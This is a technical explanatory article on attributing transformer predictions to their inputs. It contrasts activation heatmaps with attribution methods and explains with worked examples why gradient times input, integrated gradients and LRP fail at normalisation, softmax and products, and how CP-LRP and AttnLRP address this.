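# Attributing transformer predictions to their inputs, and activation heatmaps as a substitute

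## Attributions, activations and how a transformer moves information between tokens

In machine learning, an attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of a model's input, that measure how much each part contributed to something the model computed. The parts may be patches of an image or words in a sentence. Researchers use attributions to find out, for example, whether an image classifier outputs "bird" because of the bird or because of the branch underneath it.

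Attributions are hard to compute for transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models and many vision models, because each layer can mix any part of the input with any other. Researchers have proposed many methods but have not agreed that any of them is reliable. Many tools therefore show an activation heatmap, which is much easier to obtain and marks where an internal unit of the network responds most strongly. Users tend to treat the bright areas as the important ones. Whether they are right depends on how information moves through the network.

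### One image through a vision transformer

The transformer began as an architecture for language. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible and called the result the Vision Transformer (ViT).

The model first cuts the image into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels and patches of $P \times P$ pixels give $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 196. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector, which also has 768 entries in the "Base" size of the model, and the model adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The model also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This vector belongs to no patch, and the model later uses it to make its prediction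 for the whole image. The sequence then has 197 positions, called tokens, each of which holds one vector at every layer.

ViT-Base then applies twelve layers of the same design. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for all the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{Norm}(z'_\ell)).$$

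Attention is the only step in which tokens exchange anything. It runs in several parallel copies called heads, twelve per layer in ViT-Base. Within a head, three learned linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, divides by a constant, and puts the results through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. These numbers are the attention weights $a_{ij}$, and the head's output for token $i$ is a weighted sum of everyone's values:

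$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Suppose the token on a patch of empty sky gives weight 0.7 to the token on a bird's beak, 0.2 to the one on its wing and 0.1 to itself. Nine tenths of the weight in that sum then falls on the bird, and the head adds the result to the vector at the sky position.

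The feed-forward layer applies two linear maps, with a non-linear function between them, to each token's vector separately. Before both attention and the feed-forward layer, the model normalises each vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. This keeps the numbers in a workable range, but it also makes every entry of the normalised vector depend on every entry of the original.

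The plus signs in the equations represent the residual connections. Each step adds its result to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the vector at each position as a stream that every block reads from and adds to. The sum at the last layer therefore still includes the original embedding of the sky patch, along with everything attention has brought in from other tokens.

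The model computes its class scores from the class token only. It normalises the token's final vector, and a classifier turns that into a score for each class. The class token starts with no image content, so any information about the image in the scores reached the token through attention.

A convolutional network, the older standard in vision, builds each layer's output from small neighbourhoods, so a response at one position in an early or middle layer comes from nearby input. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that a ViT has little of this built-in locality, because its feed-forward layers are local but its attention is global from the first layer on. The sky token keeps its position in the grid, but after a few layers its vector may consist mostly of information about the bird.

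A transformer language model applies the same kind of layers to word pieces instead of patches, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. It has no class token, and it uses the vector at the last position to score every possible next word piece.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

An activation is the value that an internal unit takes at one layer and one token position during a forward pass. For a single image, the output of one ViT-Base layer contains 197 × 768, or about 151,000, activations.

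Individual units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated properties of the input. Researchers have therefore turned to particular combinations of units, which are directions in the space of a token's vectors. From here on, "feature" means a direction that researchers take to represent one property, such as a texture, an object part or a kind of scene.

The most common way to find features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form. Given the vector $x$ at one token, the encoder computes the feature activations $f(x)$ and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

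$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding entry of $f(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active at that token. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1,$$

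where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many features at once; $\lambda$ sets the balance. Stevens and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on ViTs that include CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text. One of their CLIP features responds to crashes of all sorts, among them car accidents, plane accidents, cartoon collisions and damaged metal.

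The SAE works on one token's vector at a time, so a feature has a separate activation at each position. An activation heatmap colours each image patch by the activation at its token and overlays the colours on the picture. The encoder receives only the vector, without the pixels or any record of how information reached it. If attention has copied information about a bird into a sky token, a bird feature can be active over the sky.

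### Three questions that one picture seems to answer

An attribution explains a particular quantity, called its target. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, set up the problem in the usual way. They choose a target neuron, normally the output for the correct class, and assign each input a contribution to it. They also describe the usual display, a heatmap with inputs that raise the target in red and inputs that lower it in blue. It looks much like an activation heatmap, which is one reason the two are easily confused.

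An attribution can also target something other than the model's output. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) take the activation of an SAE feature as the target and ask which patches drive it. With this option included, a bright patch of sky in the heatmap for a "bird" feature could raise three different questions.

Where is the feature active? The heatmap settles this. The numbers come straight out of the forward pass and involve no estimate.

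To find which parts of the input made the feature active, the target is its activation at the sky token and the candidates are all 196 patches. This requires an attribution method, or an experiment that changes patches and measures the activation.

When the question is whether a feature changed the prediction, the target is the class score and the feature is what we test. Stevens and colleagues do this by intervening on the feature. They encode a token's vector with the SAE, store the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, change the value of one feature, decode, and add the stored error back, so that the edited vector differs from the original only by the change to the feature. Then they run the rest of the computation and compare the outputs.

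Where a feature activates, what causes it to activate and how strongly the later layers use it can be completely unrelated. For example, a feature may activate over the sky because of the beak, and point in a direction that the later layers hardly use.

### Faithfulness and tests by removal

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model's computation depends on. This is hard to make precise because, as *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) acknowledges, the contribution of one input to a non-linear function is still difficult to define formally. For example, if a model computes 2 × 3 = 6, setting either factor to zero reduces the result to zero, and there is no obvious way to split the credit between them.

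The most direct measure is leave-one-out (LOO): remove one part of the input, keep the rest, and record how far the target falls. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$. In an image, "without" usually means that the experimenter paints the patch over with grey or black; the token stays in the sequence and only its content goes. The price is one run of the network for every part, so 196 extra runs for the ViT above, and Ancona and colleagues note that methods of this type can take hours on a single image.

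Insertion and deletion tests use removal to grade a ranking produced by another method. *RISE* (2018) proposed both for image classifiers. In the deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels from most to least important and plots the target against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under it is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred or empty image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example from the RISE work in which covering about 4% of an image's pixels changed its classification.

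A hypothetical image has three patches, which show a beak, a wing and some sky, and we want to attribute the activation of a bird feature at the sky token. This activation is 10 on the full image, 4 without the beak, 7 without the wing and 9 without the sky, so the leave-one-out (LOO) scores are 6 for the beak, 3 for the wing and 1 for the sky. We assume that these contributions add up and that a blank image gives 0. On the full image, the same feature has activation 2 at the beak token and 3 at the wing token. Ranking the patches by activation therefore gives sky, wing, beak, which is the reverse of the LOO ranking.

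| Order of patches | Deletion: target after 0, 1, 2, 3 steps | Area | Insertion: target after 0, 1, 2, 3 steps | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By LOO: beak, wing, sky | 10, 4, 1, 0 | 3.3 | 0, 6, 9, 10 | 6.7 |
| By activation: sky, wing, beak | 10, 9, 6, 0 | 6.7 | 0, 1, 4, 10 | 3.3 |

(Each area is measured under straight lines joining the points, with the whole image counted as a width of one.) The LOO order performs best on both tests. In real models, contributions seldom add up so neatly, and an image with parts removed is unlike any of the training images, so the results need more careful interpretation than those in this table.

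### Gradients and relevance

Since removal is slow, most attribution methods work backward through the network instead and score every input part in one pass or a few.

Gradient times input multiplies each input value by the slope of the target with respect to it:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The slope measures how sensitive the target is to a small change in the input, and multiplying it by the input gives an estimate of the input's contribution. For a token, whose embedding has hundreds of entries, the estimate is the sum of these products over all the entries. This estimate can mislead because the slope describes the function only near the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$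 the slope is zero, so the attribution is also zero, although the output is 1 entirely because of $x$.

Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 g_i(x' + t\,\Delta)\, dt,$$

where $\Delta = x - x'$ is the difference between the real input and the baseline, $g_i$ is the slope of the target with respect to input $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

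In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the target. The scores always sum to the difference between the target at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice the method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. One must still choose a definition of attribution, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which one could switch the inputs on, gives each a half. They call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective.

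Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does its bookkeeping layer by layer. It starts with the target's own value, calls this the target's relevance, and hands it back through the network, dividing it at each operation among the inputs of that operation. For a linear layer the division is proportional. If $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ is what input $i$ sends to unit $j$, then input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_k z_{kj}\right)}\, R_j.$$

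A unit with relevance 10 that received 6, 5 and −1 from three inputs passes the same amounts back to them. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the target's value.

For a purely linear function without a constant term, every method described so far gives input $i$ the same contribution, $x_i w_i$, whether one removes the input (by setting it to zero), multiplies it by the slope, integrates from zero or propagates relevance. Ancona and colleagues prove that two of these methods, LRP with the rule above and gradient times input, also agree in networks whose only non-linearity is ReLU. Transformers also multiply activations by one another in attention and divide them in normalisation,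 and there the methods give different answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They find that most methods measure association relative to some reference input, and that reading the scores as causal effects requires further assumptions, which people rarely state.

### The substitution

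This gives developers of interpretability tools a practical reason to fall back on activations, which take one forward pass to compute and whose values are not open to dispute. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) openly do this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. SemanticLens describes each unit of a vision model by the image regions that activate it. For convolutional networks, they find those regions with Concept Relevance Propagation, an extension of LRP that can trace a single unit back to the input. They had no version of it that worked on vision transformers, so for those they enlarged the grid of token activations to the size of the image and used that as the heatmap.

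A map of where a unit is active thus replaced a map of what made it active. People can easily read the bright region as the reason for the model's prediction, though the map is made without using the class score. Attention moves content between patches in every layer, so a token's vector can describe more than its own patch, and the bright region may not contain what made the unit active. Reading the map as an explanation of the prediction also assumes that later layers use each feature in proportion to how strongly it fires, which the architecture does not guarantee.

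## Where standard attribution breaks inside a transformer block

Dreyer and colleagues lacked an attribution method for vision transformers. Such a method is hard to write because a few operations in the transformer block break the arithmetic that backward methods rely on. The problem is clearest in gradient times input, which uses the derivatives unmodified.

We can apply it at every step inside the network as well as at the input. For any intermediate vector $x$, let $R(x_i) = x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, where $f$ is the target. If an operation turns $x$ into $y$, the chain rule connects the contributions on its two sides:

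$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j} \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treat this equation as an LRP rule in which the derivatives determine how each operation divides relevance among its inputs. They then check whether each operation conserves relevance, meaning that the total is the same before and after it.

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions predicts many of these totals. If multiplying all the inputs by any positive number $c$ multiplies the output $y$ by $c^k$, then

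$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = k\,y.$$

ReLU and linear maps without a constant term have $k = 1$, so the contributions of their inputs add up to the output. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if a whole network has $k = 1$, gradient times input equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline. A transformer block also contains operations with $k = 0$ and $k = 2$, and the softmax, which has no $k$.

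### Normalisation

The simplest case is RMS normalisation, which the Llama language models use. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, without subtracting the mean. For the vector (3, 4), the divisor is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.536$, so the outputs are about 0.849 and 1.131. The vector (6, 8) gives the same outputs. Rescaling the input does not change the outputs, so $k = 0$ and the contributions to each output must sum to zero.

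For the first output, the slope is about 0.181 with respect to the first entry and −0.136 with respect to the second. Multiplying these slopes by the entries, 3 and 4, gives contributions of +0.543 and −0.543. The contributions sum to zero, even though the output of 0.849 was computed only from this vector.

The negative score has a basis, because setting the second entry to zero shrinks the divisor and raises the first output from 0.849 to 1.414. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a zero-sum dynamic because when one component grows, normalisation scales down all the others. But gradient times input credits the first entry with only 0.543, even though setting that entry to zero removes the whole output of 0.849.

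Layer normalisation, the version in a ViT, subtracts the mean first and behaves the same way. In practice it also adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and this makes the output depend very slightly on the scale of the input. Ali and colleagues derive

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i).$$

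With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, about one hundred-thousandth of the total relevance remains. The formula applies only to the total, so individual entries can still receive large positive and negative scores that cancel when summed.

Layer normalisation ends by adding a learned bias, called the shift, that does not depend on the input. If the shift is 0.5, the first output in the example becomes 1.349, but the input contributions still sum to zero. FullGrad, a method that scores biases as well as inputs, assigns 0.5 to the shift and leaves 0.849 unexplained. A bias in an earlier layer can make the input's total contribution negative even when the output is positive. Suppose that (3, 4) is the sum of (2, 4), which came from the input, and a bias of (1, 0). The input part then receives 0.362 − 0.543 = −0.181 and the bias receives +0.181.

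The residual connection preserves part of the total because it carries the original vector around the normalisation. If a step computes $x + \mathrm{Norm}(x)$, the first output is 3.849 and the contributions are 3.543 and −0.543. They sum to 3, the value the residual connection carried, so they leave out the 0.849 that the normalisation branch added.

In a ViT block, that other branch contains the attention layer, so the lost attribution includes everything attention contributes. The model normalises each token separately before attention, so rescaling one token's vector does not change the branch's output, whatever attention computes. By Euler's theorem, each token's contribution through the branch is zero, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. Suppose an attention layer copies information about a beak into a sky token, and the target is a feature of the sky token right after that layer.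 Gradient times input, summed over the entries of the beak token's vector at the start of the layer, gives the beak a score of about zero.

Over several layers, gradient times input recovers some of the credit, because the beak token's vector also continues along its own residual connection, where later layers add to it and normalise the sum. Rescaling the original vector changes its share of that sum. Gradient times input therefore measures how sensitive the target is to this share, rather than how much the beak's content contributed.

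No residual connection bypasses the final normalisation before the classifier. In models such as BERT, each normalisation comes after the residual addition, so no residual connection bypasses any of them. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, had to leave BERT out when they extended one attribution method to new models, because the method was built for models that normalise before the addition.

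Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the scores from integrated gradients sum to the change in the target if the integral is exact, but an estimate from a finite number of steps can miss almost all of that change. Along the line from zero to (3, 4), nearly all the change in the normalised vector happens very close to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and 50 evenly spaced steps, the first output reaches 99.9% of its final value by the first step, and the estimated contributions sum to about 0.002 instead of 0.849. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that for any fixed number of steps the estimate goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

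### Softmax

Within an attention head, the softmax turns a query's scores against all the keys into weights. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, the first token's weight is about 0.99995. The derivative of a softmax weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is about 0.00005 here, so a small change in the score has almost no effect on the weight.

Now let the first token's value be 0 and the second's be 1. The head outputs 0.00005. If we delete the first token, all the attention weight moves to the second and the output jumps to 1. The first token therefore determines the output almost completely, by keeping attention away from the second. Gradient times input attributes 0 to the first token through its value and 10 × (−0.00005) = −0.0005 through its score.

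If we swap the values, the first token receives a contribution of 0.99995 through its value, and removing the token lowers the output by almost that much. The attention score still receives almost no attribution, so neither do the query and key that made the head attend to this token.

Edin and colleagues describe a second way for the gradient to vanish. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$, $a_j$ its weight, and $g_j = \partial f / \partial a_j$ the slope of the target with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the score is then

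$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

It is small when one token has nearly all the weight, as above. It is also small when several tokens share the weight and have the same effect on the target, because the differences $g_j - g_k$ are then near zero. In their example, three tokens have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the score of either of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. The output falls only when both scores are suppressed.

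Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and looked for it in language models. Among the top 1% of attention weights by importance, they counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and similar slopes $g$ (a standard deviation under a tenth of the mean). Every input contained such cases, on average between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. They acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary, so the counts are better evidence of how widespread the effect is than of its size. Vision transformers probably have the problem too, because neighbouring image patches often look alike, but Edin and colleagues did not test any. LOO scores also miss these cases because they are computed by removing one token at a time.

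Adding the same constant to all of a query's scores also leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the gradients with respect to those scores always sum to zero. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) calls this a conservation law of the backward pass. The gradients can reflect a preference for one token over another, but not the contribution of attending at all. When every score is zero, the head still outputs an equally weighted average of the values, but gradient times input assigns zero attribution to every score. Arras and colleagues compare this default average to a bias.

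### Dividing the credit for a product

Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. The weights come from products of queries and keys. Edin and colleagues use single numbers to show how gradient times input double-counts such products. An input of 3 gives a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 360, because the derivative has one term for the input's effect through the query and another for its effect through the key. This is the case $k = 2$ in Euler's theorem. Mehri and colleagues prove that the doubling is general. If the contributions to each of two functions, including those from biases, sum to that function's value, then the contributions to their product sum to twice the product's value.

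Halving the scores corrects the total but does not determine how much credit each input should get. You et al. show this for the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, using a rule that splits the credit for every multiplication equally. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 of the output's 24. If it first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, they receive 12, 6 and 6, even though the function is the same. LOO and gradient times input both give every input 24 regardless of the grouping. For LOO, this is because setting any input to zero removes the whole product. However, these scores add up to 72 instead of 24.

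The choice affects what an attribution means. When a sky token attends to a beak, the content comes from the beak's value, while the weight comes from the sky's query and the beak's key. There are two defensible ways to divide the credit. CP-LRP gives it all to the value, which fits the fact that the beak supplied the content. AttnLRP also sends credit through the weight, which accounts for the possibility that the head would have retrieved something else if the query had been different.

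Feed-forward layers have a milder version of the same problem. Many transformers replace ReLU with a smooth function that multiplies its input by a gate, such as SiLU, which computes $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. At $x = 1$, SiLU outputs 0.731, but gradient times input gives 0.928. Mehri and colleagues found that correcting this mismatch hardly changed their results, because the gates are often close to fully open or fully closed.

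### The total for an attention head

Ali and colleagues combine the effects of the softmax and the product in one formula. They let one sequence of vectors $x_j$ supply the keys and values and another, $x'_i$, supply the queries; in a ViT the two are the same. They leave out the value map, which is linear and can count as a separate layer, so the head outputs $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} x_j$. The contributions then satisfy

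$$\sum_j R(x_j) + \sum_i R(x'_i) = \sum_i R(o_i) + 2 \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(s_i, x)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}.$$

The last term, $\mathrm{Cov}_i(s_i, x)$, is the error. It is the covariance between the scores that token $i$ gives to the other tokens and those tokens' vectors, with the attention weights as probabilities. Ali and colleagues expect it to be non-zero in practice, because the scores are computed from those same vectors. It can be positive or negative, so gradient times input can give a head too much or too little credit.

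In a small example, a query attends to two tokens with vectors 1 and 0 and scores 1.1 and 0. The weights are about 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75. The covariance is 1.1 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21 and is counted twice, so the contributions sum to about 1.16, 55% more than the output. With scores of 10 and 0, the excess falls to 0.0009. The head then conserves relevance almost perfectly even though the attribution assigns almost none to the query and key, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that the individual contributions are right.

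### Measurements on trained models

Ali and colleagues measured the size of these violations in trained models by comparing each output score with the sum of the contributions over the input embeddings. One model judges the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), and the other is a two-layer graph transformer that recognises handwritten digits cut into irregular patches. The sums from gradient times input did not follow the outputs well in either model. For the digits, the sums and outputs were almost anticorrelated, which Ali and colleagues call surprising and do not explain. When they treated the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants, the sums followed the outputs much more closely. They say biases caused the small remaining gaps.

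LOO scores need not add up to the output either, so scores with the wrong total can still rank the words correctly. Ali and colleagues also tested the rankings. They started from a sentence of blank tokens, restored the words from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability.

| What they corrected | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
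| Nothing (gradient times input) | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention heads | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Higher scores are better. Nearly all the improvement comes from correcting layer normalisation. Correcting attention alone helps slightly on one dataset and hurts slightly on the other.

Mehri and colleagues found a similar pattern in a vision transformer called EVA2-S. They used a variant of FullGrad that also adds up contributions from every layer, and evaluated it with a deletion test on which higher scores are better. It scored 50.9 without corrections and 74.1 with all of them. Leaving out only the attention correction lowered the score to 68.0, and leaving out only the layer normalisation correction lowered it to 55.3. Leaving out both gave 63.6, so correcting attention lowered the score when normalisation was uncorrected, and the two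 errors seem to partly offset each other.

They also compared the sum of the scores with the target on 100 images and seven vision transformers, all large except EVA2-S. Gradient times input missed the target by 8.3 on average, with a range from 1.3 to 13.6 across models. Integrated gradients with 50 steps missed it by 6.2, despite its guarantee. These gaps are absolute and models differ in output range, so the gaps do not show which model is most affected.

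Whether the correction for normalisation or the one for products matters more depends on the model. Edin and colleagues removed their corrections one at a time on language models that answered yes-or-no questions, and scored the attributions by comprehensiveness, another measure based on removing the top-ranked tokens. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, removing the correction for normalisation lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.36, and removing the one for products lowered it to 0.45. For a Qwen model with three billion, removing the correction for products lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.18, while removing the one for normalisation raised it to 0.67. The correction for the softmax made little difference in either model. These models also multiply two branches inside each feed-forward layer, so they contain more products than a standard ViT.

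### From one layer to many

Attribution errors in a deep network can change the ranking of patches, because they scale different patches' scores by different factors. The factors differ because information reaches the output by many routes. ViT-Base has 24 residual additions, and at each one a signal can pass through the branch or around it. That makes about 17 million routes, not counting the choice of tokens in attention. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives along each route and adds up the results. Suppose two patches have equal effects but act through different routes. If a method overestimates one route by a factor of 1.5 at each of three layers and gets the other right, one patch's score will be about 3.4 times the other's.

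Vanishing gradients also multiply across heads. When one head's output helps form another's query, and both softmaxes are as saturated as the one with scores of 10 and 0, the gradient through both scores includes a factor of about two billionths. This influence therefore disappears from the attribution, while content that travelled through values keeps most of its score.

Convolutional networks with ReLU and batch normalisation mostly avoid this problem. Batch normalisation also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but after training it uses stored values for both. If the stored divisor were 3.536 and the stored mean zero, the vector (3, 4) would again give a first output of 0.849, and gradient times input would assign 0.849 to the first entry and 0 to the second. Convolutions and average pooling are linear, up to a constant, and ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Mehri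 and colleagues prove that if the contributions within each layer add up correctly, counting biases, then they also add up correctly across any number of layers in sequence, including layers with residual connections.

The individual scores can still mislead. The counterexample from Sundararajan and colleagues, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, uses only such operations. At $x = 2$ the total is exactly right, but the constant 1 receives all the credit and $x$ receives none.

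## Backward rules written for transformers

Most repairs for these failures change only the backward pass. They replace the ordinary derivative with a different rule at the operations that cause the failures. Researchers largely agree on the rule for normalisation, but they disagree about the rule for attention and about which operation causes the most error.

A single attention head is enough to compare the rules. Suppose a sky token's attention weights are 0.7 on a beak token, 0.2 on a wing token and 0.1 on itself. One entry of the value vectors is 10 for the beak, 5 for the wing and 0 for the sky, and the target is the head's output for that entry, 7 + 1 + 0 = 8. Deleting the beak would shift its weight to the other two tokens and lower the output by 4.7. Deleting the wing would raise the output by 0.75, because most of the wing's weight would move to the beak.

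### Attention maps weighted by gradients

Attention weights were an obvious candidate for explaining predictions. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches each later position. The result doesn't depend on which class is being explained. It also ignores the values and the feed-forward layers, as You and colleagues note. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already adapted LRP to transformers, but only to score attention heads, so it stopped the propagation before the input.

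In 2021 Chefer, Gur and Wolf made attention maps specific to a class. Their first method, as Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, describe it, weighted the attention maps by a combination of gradients and LRP-style relevance scores. Their second method used gradients alone, which gave more faithful results in layers where one sequence attends to another. For each layer it computes

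$$\bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_h\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\; A_h \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_h}\right)\right],$$

where $A_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. It then combines the layers much as rollout does.

In our example, the slope of the target with respect to each weight is the corresponding value, so the products are 7, 1 and 0. Each token gets credit for what its value added to the output. If the wing's value were −5, its product would be −1 and the method would set it to zero, so the scores never include evidence against a prediction. The method also gives no scores to units inside the feed-forward layers.

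### CP-LRP

Ali and colleagues designed CP-LRP to restore conservation in attention and normalisation. When they compute an explanation, they treat the attention weights as constants. The head then acts as a linear layer, and the usual LRP rule applies:

$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij} x_j}{\sum_k a_{ik} x_k}\, R(o_i).$$

The beak receives 7, the wing 1 and the sky 0, which add up to the output of 8. Queries and keys receive nothing, so the explanation covers what the head moved, given where it attended, but not why it attended there. For the same reason, the wing scores +1 even though deleting it would raise the output.

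For normalisation, they hold the divisor constant and keep the subtraction of the mean, which is linear. For the vector (3, 4) under RMS normalisation, the first entry then gets all of the first output, 0.849, whereas gradient times input gave the two entries +0.543 and −0.543. This rule has the same kind of drawback as the one for attention. The second entry lowers the first output by enlarging the divisor, but it gets no score for that.

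Neither rule needs special code. The programmer applies `detach()`, which blocks derivatives, to the attention weights and the divisors, then runs gradient times input. This is no slower than ordinary gradient times input and is usually faster, because the backward pass skips part of the computation.

Ali and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets of film reviews, tweets, dialogue, molecules and handwritten digits. When they restored input parts from most to least relevant, CP-LRP had the largest area under the curve on all nine. Its lead over gradient times input varied a lot. The area rose from 0.646 to 0.707 for molecules, but only from 0.942 to 0.948 for digits. Correcting the totals did little for the ranking on digits, even though the digit model was the one whose totals had been almost anticorrelated with its outputs.

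They also used the method to look for gender bias in a sentiment classifier. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, though common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" raised the sentiment score the most.

The name CP-LRP can refer to slightly different methods. Arras and colleagues point out that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the rule that passes a unit's relevance unchanged through the activation functions in feed-forward layers.

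### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues object that excluding the softmax from the backward pass leaves it unexplained. Their method, AttnLRP, sends relevance through the attention weights as well as the values, which requires a rule for products and one for the softmax.

The product rule gives each factor half. They derive it from Shapley values with a baseline of zero: neither factor produces anything without the other, so they share the credit equally. For a weight $a_{ij}$ this gives

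$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij} v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \varepsilon}\, R(o_{ip}),$$

where $p$ runs over the entries of the value vector. The formula for a value is the same except that it sums over the query positions $i$. In our example, the values of the beak, wing and sky receive 3.5, 0.5 and 0, and so do their weights.

The softmax rule then passes relevance from the weights to the scores:

$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(a_j) - a_j \sum_k R(a_k)\Big).$$

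This is gradient times input at a softmax, written in terms of relevance. In our example, scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 produce the weights. The beak's score receives 1.95 × (3.5 − 0.7 × 4) ≈ 1.36, the wing's 0.69 × (0.5 − 0.2 × 4) ≈ −0.21, and the sky's 0. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so the product rule applies again and gives half of the score's relevance to each. The final shares are about 4.2 for the beak, 0.4 for the wing and 0.6 for the sky token, which supplied the query. The wing's key gets a small negative share because attention to the wing reduces attention to the beak.

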